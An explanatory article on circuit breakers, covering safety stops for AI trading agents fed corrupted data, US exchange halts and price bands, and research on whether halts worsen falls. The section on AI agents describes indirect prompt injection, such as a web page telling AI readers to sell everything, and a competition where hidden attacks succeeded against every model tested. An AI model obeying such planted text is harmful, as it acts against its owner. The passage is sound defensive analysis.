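# Circuit breakers for automated agents acting on corrupted or anomalous data feeds

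## What is a circuit breaker, and how can bad data mislead an automated agent?

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts or limits a system's actions when a measured signal crosses a preset line. The name comes from the electrical switch that opens when too much current flows through a circuit. US stock exchanges adopted the idea after the crash of October 1987, to give traders time to think during a steep fall. Programmers build breakers into online services, where they cut off calls to a server that keeps failing. Researchers now propose them for AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. (In machine learning "circuit breaker" also names a training method that interrupts a model's harmful outputs, which is a different thing.)

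Every circuit breaker depends on a measurement. An electrical breaker measures the current in its own wire and is rarely wrong. A trading program has only a data feed, which is a stream of outside information such as prices or news. Feeds can freeze or contain errors, and sometimes they contain forged data. The program's breaker often reads the same feed, so one fault can mislead both.

### The five parts of a breaker

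For example, a simple agent might read the price of one share every minute. The share has been trading at $50. The agent buys 100 shares if the price is more than 2% below the average of the previous sixty readings, and sells 100 if it is more than 2% above. The owner adds a circuit breaker that stops the agent from placing orders when a reading differs from that average by more than 10%, until the readings return to within 5% of it.

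The trigger is the signal the breaker watches, here the gap between the latest price and the hourly average, which traders call a reference price. The threshold is the trigger value at which the breaker acts, here 10%. The scope is what the breaker stops, here one agent. The action is what the breaker does within that scope, which is to block orders. The reset is the rule for resuming normal operation, here a gap of 5% or less. In 2025 the European Union's markets regulator, ESMA, drafted a form on which trading venues would report much the same details each year, including the type of breaker, the reference price, the minimum length of a halt and how trading restarts.

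A circuit breaker can cover far more than one agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes tiered circuit breakers for a future economy of AI agents, ranging from rate limits on a few unusually fast agents to a pause of all non-essential agent activity.

A breaker can also take a milder action than a block, such as slowing the agent to one order an hour, cancelling the orders it has already sent, or handing each decision to a person. The New York Stock Exchange long had a slowing rule, its "collar", for index arbitrage, in which programs trade baskets of shares against futures on an index. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2007), once the market had moved a set distance from the previous close, programs could enter arbitrage orders only as "buy minus" or "sell plus". Roughly, during a fall a program could sell only after the price had ticked up. The exchange moved to abolish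 the collar in the same notice.

### Five kinds of data fault

Bad data can mislead the share-trading agent in at least five ways. Forged reports and hidden instructions become a danger once the owner lets a language model make the decisions and read news as well as prices.

| Fault | Example | Does the 10% threshold catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or stale data | The feed freezes at $48.50 while the real price moves on | No, though a limit on the age of the data may |
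| A wrong value | $50.00 arrives as $5.00 | Yes, if the error is large |
| A true but extreme value | Bad results really do send the share to $40 | It trips, exactly as it would for an error |
| A fabricated but plausible report | A forged press release announces that the chief executive has resigned | Not before the price moves |
| Text that carries hidden instructions | A web page includes a line telling AI readers to sell everything | No |

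Engineers have catalogued the ways physical sensors produce missing or wrong values. *Tureis* (2026), a study of smart-home devices, distinguishes sensors that shut down from sensors that keep sending incorrect data. It lists the common forms of incorrect data as isolated outliers, longer spikes, readings stuck at one value, heavy noise and slow drift. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) adds weakened signals and stretched or compressed timing, and traces missing values to delays in transmission and synchronisation.

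A stuck feed can make an agent trade repeatedly on a wrong price without tripping the circuit breaker. Suppose the feed freezes at $48.50 after an hour at $50. The frozen price is 3% below the average, so the agent buys, and a minute later it buys again. The average falls slowly as frozen readings replace older ones, and the agent places 21 orders, for 2,100 shares in total, before the gap narrows to 2%. It pays whatever the real price is at the time of each order. The breaker never acts because the gap it measures is 3% at most. A second trigger, based on the age of the last data point, would catch a feed that has gone silent, but not one that keeps sending the old price with a new timestamp. To catch that, the owner needs a further test that checks whether the price has stayed constant for longer than this share's price ever does.

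A breaker can also miss wrong values. A misplaced decimal point trips it at once, but misreporting $50 as $48 is a 4% error, which is large enough to cause a purchase without tripping the breaker. Drift can go undetected for even longer, because a moving average shifts with it.

When a value is extreme but true, the threshold works as designed but may still do harm. One example involves a data filter, which is in effect a circuit breaker that acts on a single reading. On April 20, 2020, the price of a US crude oil futures contract fell below zero and settled at minus $37.63 a barrel. *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021), a settled case from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, describes what followed at one broker. The broker's price-distribution system rejected negative prices as errors, so customers who held two related contracts could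 not see the real price or enter orders to get out. The broker's credit system never received the negative prices either. It therefore overvalued those accounts and did not start the automatic sales that normally follow when an account runs short. Losses exceeded $82.57 million, though a separate fault contributed by letting customers open more than three times as many of one contract as the broker's margin rules should have allowed. The exchange operator had been sending notices about negative prices since April 3.

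No limit on the size of a number would have helped there, because the number was right. A program with only one feed cannot distinguish a real fall to minus $37.63 from a corrupted reading. It needs something to compare the reading with, such as a second source or, in this case, the exchange's notices.

A circuit breaker with a price threshold cannot detect a fabricated report until trading on that report moves the price. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, cite the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes in 2000. Any price feed that showed the fall was accurate. The false information was in what the sellers had read, so a breaker on the price could act only after many of them had sold. Wang and Saxena also point out that software that scans for hidden instructions misses a forged headline, because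 the headline contains only false news and no instructions.

### False trips and missed trips

A breaker can fail in two ways. It can stop the agent when nothing is wrong, which engineers call a false trip or spurious trip, or it can fail to stop the agent when something is wrong, which is a missed trip. Lowering the threshold causes more false trips but fewer missed ones.

*AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing large groups of AI agents, includes a circuit breaker that freezes an agent when its output departs from a reference pattern by more than two standard deviations. If normal departures follow a bell curve, about 2.28% of normal outputs will exceed that threshold, which the designers explicitly accept. Human supervisors can tighten the threshold to 1.5 standard deviations or loosen it to 3.

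The same three settings can be tried on the share-trading agent, with a trigger that fires only when the signal is unusually high. The agent takes 390 readings in a six-and-a-half-hour US trading day. This example assumes that normal readings follow a bell curve, and that readings during a typical fault average 2.5 standard deviations higher with the same spread.

| Threshold, in standard deviations | False trips per day | Share of faults missed |
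|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 26 | 16% |
| 2 | 9 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 69% |

The best row depends on how common faults are and how much harm each kind of failure does. If a fault turns up in one reading every hundred trading days, moving from 3 to 2 standard deviations adds more than eight false trips a day and catches about one extra fault every 260 days. The change is worthwhile only if a missed trip does at least roughly 2,200 times as much harm as a false one. That probably isn't the case for an agent buying 100 shares, but it might be for one that controls a pension fund or a chemical reactor.

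The bell curve makes the looser settings look better than they are, because real prices make extreme moves more often than it predicts. *AgentCity* proposes setting the threshold from the observed records instead if the data do not fit the curve. The threshold also has to suit current conditions. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, reports in *Mechanisms Used By Trading Venues To Manage Extreme Volatility* (2018) that Canada's market regulator widened its thresholds for single shares before the US election of November 2016, because large genuine moves were likely that night.

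Moving the threshold never reduces both kinds of failure at once. Reducing both requires better information, which is why industrial safety systems often compare readings from several independent sensors before they act.

### Restarting

The share-trading agent stops at a gap of 10% and restarts when the gap falls to 5%. The condition for restarting is stricter than the condition for stopping, which engineers call hysteresis. Without it, a price that was 10.1% away one minute and 9.9% the next would repeatedly switch the agent off and on.

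New York's collar had the same feature. According to *Commission Approves Changes to NYSE Rule 80A ("Collar Rule")* (1999), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the old restriction began when the Dow Jones Industrial Average had moved 50 points from its previous close and ended when the index came back within 25 points. The SEC approved new levels of 2% and 1% in February 1999.

Software breakers require more evidence to restore service than to stop it again. In Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a design guide for programmers, the breaker opens after a set number of failed requests within a set time and refuses all requests while a timer runs. It then enters a "half-open" state and lets a few trial requests through. A run of successes restores normal service, but a single failure opens the breaker again. The guide warns that a breaker that tries again too soon will flip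 back and forth, while one that waits too long will keep refusing requests after the fault has gone. It also recommends a manual override where recovery times vary a lot.

Bad data makes the reset harder than either example suggests. Suppose the agent's feed sticks at $5. The breaker correctly trips at once, but the hourly average keeps absorbing the false readings. After sixty minutes the average is also $5, so the breaker resets while the feed is still faulty. When the feed recovers, the breaker trips on the first true reading of $50. The owner could prevent this by freezing the average when the breaker first trips. But after a genuine and lasting fall to $40, the price may then never come back within 5% of the old average, and the agent would stay off until somebody intervenes. ESMA's draft form includes a question on how trading venues update the reference price when trading resumes.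 For an agent on an unreliable feed, the update method is at least as important as the threshold.

### What an AI agent adds

Bad data can give a conventional trading program a wrong number, but an AI agent also reads free text, which can contain commands. Prompt injection is text planted in an agent's inputs that the agent treats as an instruction. Researchers call the attack indirect when the text arrives through outside material, such as a web page or an email.

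The weakness comes from how language models take in their input. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the owner's instructions and the outside material reach the model as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), all processed by the same layers of the network. Training can teach a model to give the owner's instructions priority, but the design doesn't guarantee that it will. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

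*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of the time. To succeed, they had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it in its final reply. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and attacks worked against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even the lowest rate is not very reassuring when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently at 0.5%, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 140 attempts.

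A numeric threshold cannot detect the planted sentence, but it can block a trade that results from it. A cap on how many shares the agent may sell in an hour would stop an order to sell everything, whatever text prompted it, though a patient attacker could stay under the cap with small trades. A detector for suspicious text is not a complete solution either. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* stresses that a model does not necessarily follow an injected instruction it receives, so a detector may flag text that the model would have ignored.

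AI agents also differ in speed. They take seconds or minutes to decide, which is very slow for a market. Wang and Saxena report that TradingAgents, a widely used academic design in which several language-model roles confer before each trade, takes over 240 seconds per decision. They estimate that a reaction time of about 10 seconds would suffice in a sudden shock, even for a strategy that trades daily. If the share-trading agent took four minutes to decide, it would act on stale data even if the feed were perfect, because every order would rest on a price four readings old. A breaker for such an agent therefore needs a fast path, a fixed safety rule that acts without waiting for the language model.

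A bad feed can also mislead many agents at once. Wang and Saxena note that the brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, and many agents are likely to share a model or a news feed. They may not act identically, since their owners give them different instructions and amounts of money, but their errors tend to coincide. Wang and Saxena cite a prediction-market study in which ten AI forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones. If 10,000 copies of the share-trading agent read the same frozen feed, each makes its 21 purchases of 100 shares. Together they buy 21 million shares, but a breaker that monitors one agent at a time registers only 2,100.

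## How do stock exchanges decide when to halt trading?

US stock exchanges automatically halt trading across the whole market when a share index falls too far in a day, and pause trading in a single share when its price moves too fast.

Neither existed before the crash of October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%, according to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers*. In its January 1988 report, known as the Brady report, a presidential task force under Nicholas Brady argued that the disorder had itself acted as a set of improvised circuit breakers, because the market could absorb only so much selling. It thought designing halts in advance was far better than depending on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The exchanges adopted their first halts later that year.

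### From points to percentages

The first thresholds were fixed numbers of points. A fall of 250 points in the Dow from the previous close stopped trading for one hour, and a fall of 400 points stopped it for two. In 1988, those were falls of 12% and 19%, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the US exchanges with advisers from large trading firms. As share prices rose over the next decade, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in January 1997, but by then even those were falls of only 5.4% and 8.5%. They had also halved the length of the halts.

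The halts were first triggered on October 27, 1997. The Dow was down 350 points at 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for 30 minutes. It fell another 200 points after the restart and hit the second threshold at 3:30 p.m., which closed the market for the day. This was, in effect, a false trip caused by an outdated threshold. The original threshold of 250 points would have been a fall of about 3.2% by then, and 350 points was just 4.54%. SEC staff found that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they saw little evidence that the market had been running out of buyers.

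In April 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds, halting trading when the Dow fell by 10%, 20% or 30%. The 10% halt did not apply after 2:30 p.m. These thresholds were much wider than the previous ones, and they did not trigger a halt during the flash crash of May 2010.

### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, a mutual-fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. According to the joint report that the CFTC and the SEC published that autumn, the program aimed to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The volume feed was accurate but a poor guide to demand, because high-speed traders were passing the same contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume without adding lasting buyers,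 and the program responded by selling faster. Aggressive selling of the futures sent the index down about 3% in four minutes, according to Gordon (2010) in *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'*.

The futures had their own circuit breaker, called Stop Price Logic, which paused trading for five seconds. It interrupts chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a certain level, and which can set one another off. Duffy (2010), Senate testimony from the chairman of the exchange operator CME Group, describes what triggered the pause. At about 2:45:28 p.m., sales of 1,100 contracts pushed the price down 12.75 points, or a little over 1%, in roughly half a second. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, which had mostly been 0.25 points, briefly widened to 6.5. Five seconds is too short for a person to think but long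 enough for trading programs to post new buy orders. The futures had reached their low by the time of the pause, and they rose afterwards.

The stock market had no equivalent pause. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. the Dow dropped about 9%, just short of the 10% threshold, and even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading at that hour. The New York Stock Exchange did slow automatic trading in individual shares that had moved too far. According to CME Group, it did this for Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52, Accenture at 2:46:10 and 3M at 2:50:36. But the slowdown applied only on that exchange, and brokers' systems sent the orders to other venues, where there were possibly fewer buyers, and the shares kept falling.

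Some of those orders met only stub quotes, which are placeholder bids, often of a cent, that market makers posted to satisfy a duty to quote and never expected to honour. The joint report counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before. Some went through at a cent or less and others at $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled them. But the MWCB Working Group notes that about 86% of securities never fell 10% below their 2:40 p.m. price.

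The five-second pause may have ended the fall in the futures. CME Group points out that futures and shares had moved almost in tandem until the pause, when the futures stopped falling and the shares did not. The timing fits, but CME had an obvious interest in crediting the pause, and a single event cannot show what would have happened without it. Buyers might have returned anyway at a price that low. The case against the New York brake seems stronger, because slowing a share in one place while it trades freely elsewhere moves the selling without stopping it.

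### Price bands for single shares

The exchanges' first remedy was a simple circuit breaker for shares in the S&P 500. Gordon reports that it halted trading in a share for five minutes if the price rose or fell 10% within five minutes, and that about 30 of these shares had fallen that far on May 6. Because the breaker acted only after a trade had taken place, one mistaken trade could halt a healthy share. In 2012 the SEC approved a replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), which blocks trades outside moving price bands. LULD applies to every US stock exchange between 9:30 a.m. and 4:00 p.m.

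LULD starts from a reference price, which is the average price of the share's trades over the previous five minutes. At the start of the day, it uses the opening price instead, or the previous close if the share opens without a trade. Two central data processors combine the feeds from all the exchanges, calculate the reference price, and publish an upper and a lower band around it. Exchanges must prevent trades outside these bands, so they all depend on the processors to get the bands right, which the processors failed to do in June 2024.

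The width of the price band depends on the type of security and its previous closing price, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). Tier 1 contains the shares in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, a broader index of large companies, along with the more heavily traded exchange-traded products (funds and similar products that trade like shares). Tier 2 contains almost everything else, including all leveraged products, which multiply the daily movement of whatever they track.

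| Previous closing price | Tier 1 band | Tier 2 band |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

The bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day for all Tier 1 securities, and for Tier 2 securities under $3.

A Tier 1 share with a reference price of $25 has price bands at $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, the share enters a limit state, in which trading continues but only at or within the bands. If buyers take the whole offer or the seller cancels it within 15 seconds, the limit state ends. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share must declare a five-minute trading pause, which applies on all exchanges. The same process applies in reverse if the highest bid reaches $26.25.

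The 15-second wait filters out many false trips. A single careless order can push a share's price to its band, but only a lasting shortage of buyers or sellers keeps it there. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, so only about one limit state in nine led to a pause. There were still around 43 pauses on an average trading day. Roughly 65% of the pauses were in Tier 2 company shares priced at $3 or more, which made up 41% of all symbols.

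LULD also defines a straddle state, in which, for example, the best bid is below the lower band while the best offer is still inside the bands. Nobody can sell to that bidder, but no order is stuck at the band. The listing exchange can choose to pause trading during a straddle state. More than a million straddle states occurred in 2025. The committee regards them mostly as a sign of wide gaps between bids and offers early in the morning.

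After a pause, the listing exchange reopens the share with an auction. It gathers buy and sell orders and looks for the single price at which the most shares can trade. Many exchanges set a collar, a range within which that price must fall, and extend the auction if the orders would produce a price outside it. Nasdaq had not yet adopted these extensions in March 2020, so the MWCB Working Group could compare exchange-traded products with and without them. Products without them were more likely to hit a price band again within five or thirty minutes of reopening. Different exchanges list different products, which may explain part of the difference.

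### How fast must a price fall?

Because the reference price follows the market, LULD measures speed more than distance. Suppose a Tier 1 share falls steadily at r% a minute. The average over the last five minutes is roughly the price at the midpoint of that window, two and a half minutes ago. Since then the share has lost another 2.5r%, so it now trades about 2.5r% below its average. It reaches a 5% band only when

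2.5r ≥ 5, that is, r ≥ 2.

So the share has to fall by about 2% a minute. With a 10% band, the figure is 4% a minute.

This calculation treats the reference price as a smooth moving average, but the published price moves in steps. The processors replace it only after it has stood for at least 30 seconds, and only if the new average differs from it by at least 1%. During a steady fall, the published price can therefore be up to 1% too high just before an update. This puts the band closer to the market price, and a fall of about 1.6% a minute is enough to reach it. If trading speeds up as the price drops, the band becomes harder to reach, because the average counts trades rather than minutes. The latest and lowest prices then get more weight, which keeps the reference price closer to the market.

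Slower falls never trigger a pause. A share that lost 1% every minute would be down about 45% after an hour without ever trading more than about 3.5% below its reference price. The share-trading agent's hourly average missed slow drift in the same way. This is a defensible choice for LULD, since a fall that takes an hour gives buyers time to look at the price and step in, which they lacked in the Flash Crash. But LULD offers little protection if the sellers are all working from the same slowly worsening data.

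### Halting the whole market

Market-wide halts measure price falls from a reference price that stays fixed all day, so they can catch a slow fall if it affects enough shares. After the Flash Crash, the exchanges replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500 as the benchmark, lowered the thresholds and let the first two levels operate until 3:25 p.m.

Each morning, one of the central processors calculates three values that are 7%, 13% and 20% below the index's previous close. If the index closed at 7,000, they would be 6,510, 6,090 and 5,600. From 9:30 a.m., the processor receives a new index value every second. A fall to the first value stops trading in all shares and stock options for 15 minutes, and a fall to the second stops it for another 15. Each of these halts can happen only once a day. A fall to the third value, at any time of day, closes the market until the next trading day. After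 a 15-minute halt, each listing exchange runs auctions to reopen trading in its own shares. The other exchanges wait for new LULD bands before they resume trading in a share, so in practice they wait for its listing exchange.

Market-wide halts depend on the S&P 500 index being calculated correctly. The MWCB Working Group considered using the price of a traded product instead, such as an S&P 500 fund, but decided that a brief rush of orders could distort it too easily. In December 2020 such a rush sent SPY, the largest of these funds, from around $365 to $378.46 and back to $367.50 in less than a second. An index of 500 shares is much harder to distort, but only one company, S&P Dow Jones Indices, calculates it. Although the company does so separately at three data centres and compares the results, the group called the index "a single point of failure". The group recommended that an independent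 organisation also calculate the index, which the company said it intended to arrange.

### The four halts of March 2020

The 7% threshold first came into play as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The index reached it four times in eight trading days.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
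| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

On March 18 the market began dropping at around 10:45 a.m. and took more than two hours to reach the threshold. The decline was far too slow to trigger the moving bands for most stocks, so only one stock in the S&P 500 had an LULD pause before the halt.

On March 16, trading halted one second after the open, before most of the index's shares had completed an opening auction on their home exchange. The index reflected the fall that quickly partly because its provider had begun using prices from all exchanges after the disorderly morning of August 24, 2015.

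The halt mechanism worked, and more than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time. Futures stopped late because CME did not receive the processors' messages and relied on a conference call with the stock exchanges. Its staff halted futures by hand about a minute after each breach, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. The options exchanges cancelled around 5,000 trades that had reached the options data feed after the halts began.

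Price limits on futures also left stock traders with less information. On the nights before the first three halts, S&P 500 futures fell 5%, the most allowed overnight, so traders waiting for the stock market to open couldn't tell whether the futures pointed to a fall of 5% or 8%. CME widened the overnight limit to 7% that October at the request of an industry task force. It also agreed to restart futures trading ten minutes into a stock market halt, so that futures prices could guide the reopening auctions.

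The MWCB Working Group concluded that the system had worked as intended and that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. All the S&P 500 shares reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Prices were more volatile than usual on those days, but soon after the reopening auctions volatility fell to about the level of other days in that turbulent spring. The group found no sign of a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a threshold triggers a halt. It recommended making the 2012 rules permanent and keeping the thresholds unchanged, noting that the index had fallen 7% or more within a day only 16 times since 1962.

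The evidence that the halts calmed the market is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the open, and the group describes the first fifteen minutes of the day as often the most volatile, so prices would probably have settled somewhat anyway. The group also had no comparable days on which the index fell 7% and trading continued, and it was judging a system that its own members ran. The finding that the halts did no obvious harm is easier to accept, because buyers and sellers came back promptly each time.

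Some of the experts consulted initially doubted that the market should halt so soon after the open. They considered starting the measurement at 9:45 a.m. or using a higher threshold for the first fifteen minutes. They rejected both options, largely because either change would have left investors less protected at the time of day when prices are most volatile and technical faults are most likely.

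### Trading at night

The daytime rules have barely changed since. The LULD Plan Operating Committee reports no substantive amendments in 2025, and CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* still lists the same 7%, 13% and 20% limits for its daytime futures. The big change came on December 6, 2026, when several large exchanges, including Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange's Arca platform, began trading from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Until then, overnight trading took place through brokers and private venues. It made up only 0.8% of all trading in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US stock markets launch overnight trading* (2026).

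Few people trade overnight, so a five-minute average might be based on a handful of trades or none, and the rules for these hours use fixed bands instead. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) describes two reference prices, the official close and the last ordinary-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper band is 20% above the higher. Suppose a share closes at $50 and falls to $40 by 7:45 p.m. after a poor earnings report. It can trade overnight between $32 and $60. If the exchanges had used only the closing price, the lower band would have been $40, and the share would have started the night already at that limit.

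At night, a share that reaches a price band cannot trade beyond it, but trading does not pause. The listing exchange may halt the share at its discretion, for instance if orders keep arriving outside the bands. The halt then lasts until the night session ends, which is much longer than five minutes. The SEC reasons that the next session will probably have more buyers and sellers to find a sensible price.

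The bands also have a minimum width of $3 on each side for shares that closed at $1 or more. For a $10 share, that means a range of $7 to $13, or 30% each way. A share with a reference price of $2 has no effective floor, because its lower band would be below zero. The exchanges describe these bands as a first phase and plan to propose revised ones after collecting data from overnight trading.

Index futures have tighter limits at night. CME Group allows S&P 500 futures to move at most 7% either way, and pauses them for two minutes if they move more than 3.5% within an hour. Wider limits are reasonable for a single share, which can lose a fifth of its value on news that hardly affects the index.

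Shares trade without LULD bands or market-wide halts from 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m. and from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. The exchanges chose to end the overnight bands at 4 a.m. so that prices could respond freely to earnings and other important news, which companies often publish before the market opens. As a result, no band would limit how far prices moved in response to a forged announcement released at 7 a.m.

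## Do trading halts calm markets or make falls worse?

Short halts in single shares appear to calm trading, or at least to do little harm. A halt that could close a whole market for the day is riskier, because traders may sell early for fear of being unable to sell later, which makes the halt more likely. The evidence for this is patchy, since market-wide halts are rare and their rules differ from country to country.

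### Why stop trading?

The main argument for halts is that they give people time. Traders can find out why the price fell, and brokers can look for buyers who weren't watching the market. Borrowers can also meet margin calls, which are demands for more cash when shares bought with borrowed money lose value. If they don't pay, the broker sells the shares, which pushes the price down further.

A pause may also stop a run. *Circuit breakers and market runs* compares some falls in share prices to the run on Silicon Valley Bank. In a bank run, people withdraw their money mainly because they expect others to do so. Shareholders can likewise sell a share they would rather keep, because they expect everybody else to sell it. A halt removes the advantage of selling first, at least for a few minutes. But the paper warns that a badly chosen threshold can start a run.

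One argument against halts is that they only postpone the fall when bad news is true, since the share is worth less whether or not anyone can trade it. Winkelmann (2025), who studied E-mini futures, argues that simple breaker rules cause this delay, and found that prices tended to overshoot before they settled. Halts also block sales by investors who need money that day, such as a fund that has to pay departing clients. Traders who fear this have a reason to sell before the halt begins.

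### The magnet effect

The magnet effect is the rush to sell before a halt. In 1994 the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam explained it with a model of two trading periods, summarised by Jian, Zhu and colleagues in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. In the model, some traders have to sell for reasons unrelated to the share's value, such as needing cash. Without a circuit breaker, they spread their sales over both periods. With one, they sell earlier when the price is near the threshold, because a halt might stop them from selling in the second period.

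For example, suppose a trader has to sell 10,000 shares in two batches. Selling x thousand shares at once lowers the price the trader gets by x cents a share, and the price recovers between batches. There is a chance q that trading halts before the second batch, in which case the trader expects to lose 50 cents on each unsold share. The expected cost, in units of $10, is

x² + (1 − q)(10 − x)² + 50q(10 − x),

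which is lowest when x = (10 + 15q) / (2 − q). If a halt is impossible, the trader sells 5,000 shares in each batch. If the chance of a halt is 20%, the first batch rises to about 7,200 shares, and at 40% the trader sells everything immediately. Larger first batches push the price closer to the threshold, which makes a halt more likely and gives other traders the same reason to hurry.

Subrahmanyam assumed that some people must sell, but *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows that a magnet effect can arise without forced selling, in a market with no hidden information. In the model, detailed in an earlier draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), two groups of investors trade one stock, which pays a single dividend at the end of the day. News about the dividend arrives continuously. One group judges the news correctly, while the other overreacts, becoming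 too optimistic after good news and too pessimistic after bad. Whichever group is more optimistic borrows from the other to buy extra stock. Trading stops for the rest of the day if the price falls below (1 − α) times its opening level, where α is the breaker's threshold.

The halt hurts the optimists because they are in debt. While the market is open, they can sell stock to reduce their debt as the price falls. During a halt they cannot, and a very low dividend would leave them unable to repay. They therefore clear all their debt before the halt by selling their extra stock to the pessimists, who buy only at a price they think is fair. As a result, the pessimists alone set the price at the threshold that triggers the halt, however little money they have.

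Suppose optimists own 90% of the wealth and think the stock is worth $100, while pessimists think it is worth $90. Without a breaker, the price is an average weighted by wealth, or about $99. At the moment of a halt, it must be $90. If pessimists owned half the wealth, the price without a breaker would be about $95, so the halt would change it less. The breaker therefore distorts the price most when pessimists own little of the wealth, which surprised the researchers.

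Prices become more volatile before a halt because investors anticipate it. Bad news lowers the expected dividend and also makes a halt more likely, which moves the price towards the pessimists' valuation. The news therefore moves the price further than it would without a breaker. This effect is strongest close to the threshold and early in the day, when a halt would lock investors in for longest.

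The breaker thus makes the price more likely to reach the threshold. In the model, the added risk is negligible while the price is far from the threshold and generally grows as the price approaches. It disappears just before the threshold, when the price would almost certainly have fallen that far anyway. Chen, Petukhov and Wang point out that this makes past data a poor guide for choosing a threshold. If an index fell 5% on one day in a hundred before the breaker existed, such falls would be more common once it was in place.

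Halts also have some benefits in the model. A tighter threshold narrows the typical gap between the day's highest and lowest prices and makes very large gaps rarer, which could spare some borrowers a forced sale. But prices swing more within that narrower range.

Whether a halt helps or hurts investors depends on why they trade. Some trades share risk, as when a cautious saver sells shares to someone more willing to bear a loss, and a halt blocks these useful trades. Other trades are bets by people who are wrong about the company, and a halt limits their losses. Chen and colleagues stressed the harm to risk sharing in their 2017 draft, but in the 2024 version they conclude that the overall effect can be good or bad, depending on which kind of trading matters more.

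### What traders do near a threshold

Market-wide halts are too rare to study directly, so Chen and colleagues measured how far the market was from the nearest halt threshold at each moment. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes their results, which are based on trades in E-mini S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020. As the market approached a threshold, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, trading volume increased, and price changes became more skewed towards large falls.

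All of this matches the model, but prices also become more volatile during steep falls in markets without a breaker. A stronger test would compare falls with and without the threat of a halt. Jian and colleagues did this using second-by-second index futures data from China, which had a market-wide breaker for only four trading days in January 2016. Near the threshold, ordinary volatility and the chance of a further fall stayed about the same, but sudden price jumps became more likely, especially downward ones. Demand for immediate trades also rose, while the supply of standing offers did not. In a control period without the breaker, the index also moved far enough to have triggered it, but being near the same level had no significant effect on jumps. This is better evidence that the breaker itself mattered, though it rests on only two days with halts.

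*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 volatility interruptions, which are brief trading halts, on two large European venues. Trading activity, volatility and the aggressiveness of orders gradually declined as prices neared the threshold for a halt. This is the opposite of a magnet effect, in which prices move faster toward the threshold as they approach it. Before halts triggered by a fall, prices had begun to recover.

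Studies of March 2020 also reached different conclusions. Research by WFE, the stock exchanges' trade body, found that US traders held back from aggressive trading just before the market-wide halts. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined nine halts in six countries that month and found that prices accelerated towards the threshold. Trading volume usually fell, however, which suggests a shortage of buyers more than a rush of sellers.

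One possible explanation for the disagreement is that traders can only race towards a threshold if they know where it is. Clapham's data count against this, because trading slowed in the same way whether the venue disclosed its thresholds or kept them secret.

The scope of the halt might matter more. An investor who can't sell one share can reduce the risk by selling futures or similar shares, but a market-wide halt prevents most of those trades. Scope can't be the whole explanation either, because Jian and colleagues list some studies of limits on single shares that found a magnet effect and others that did not.

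The length of a halt seems the most promising explanation. European interruptions are short, whereas reaching China's higher threshold closed the market until the next day, as a halt does in Chen's model. A trader has little reason to sell at a bad price to avoid a wait of a few minutes. But this is an inference from the pattern of results. These studies did not test it directly, and European and Chinese markets differ in many other ways.

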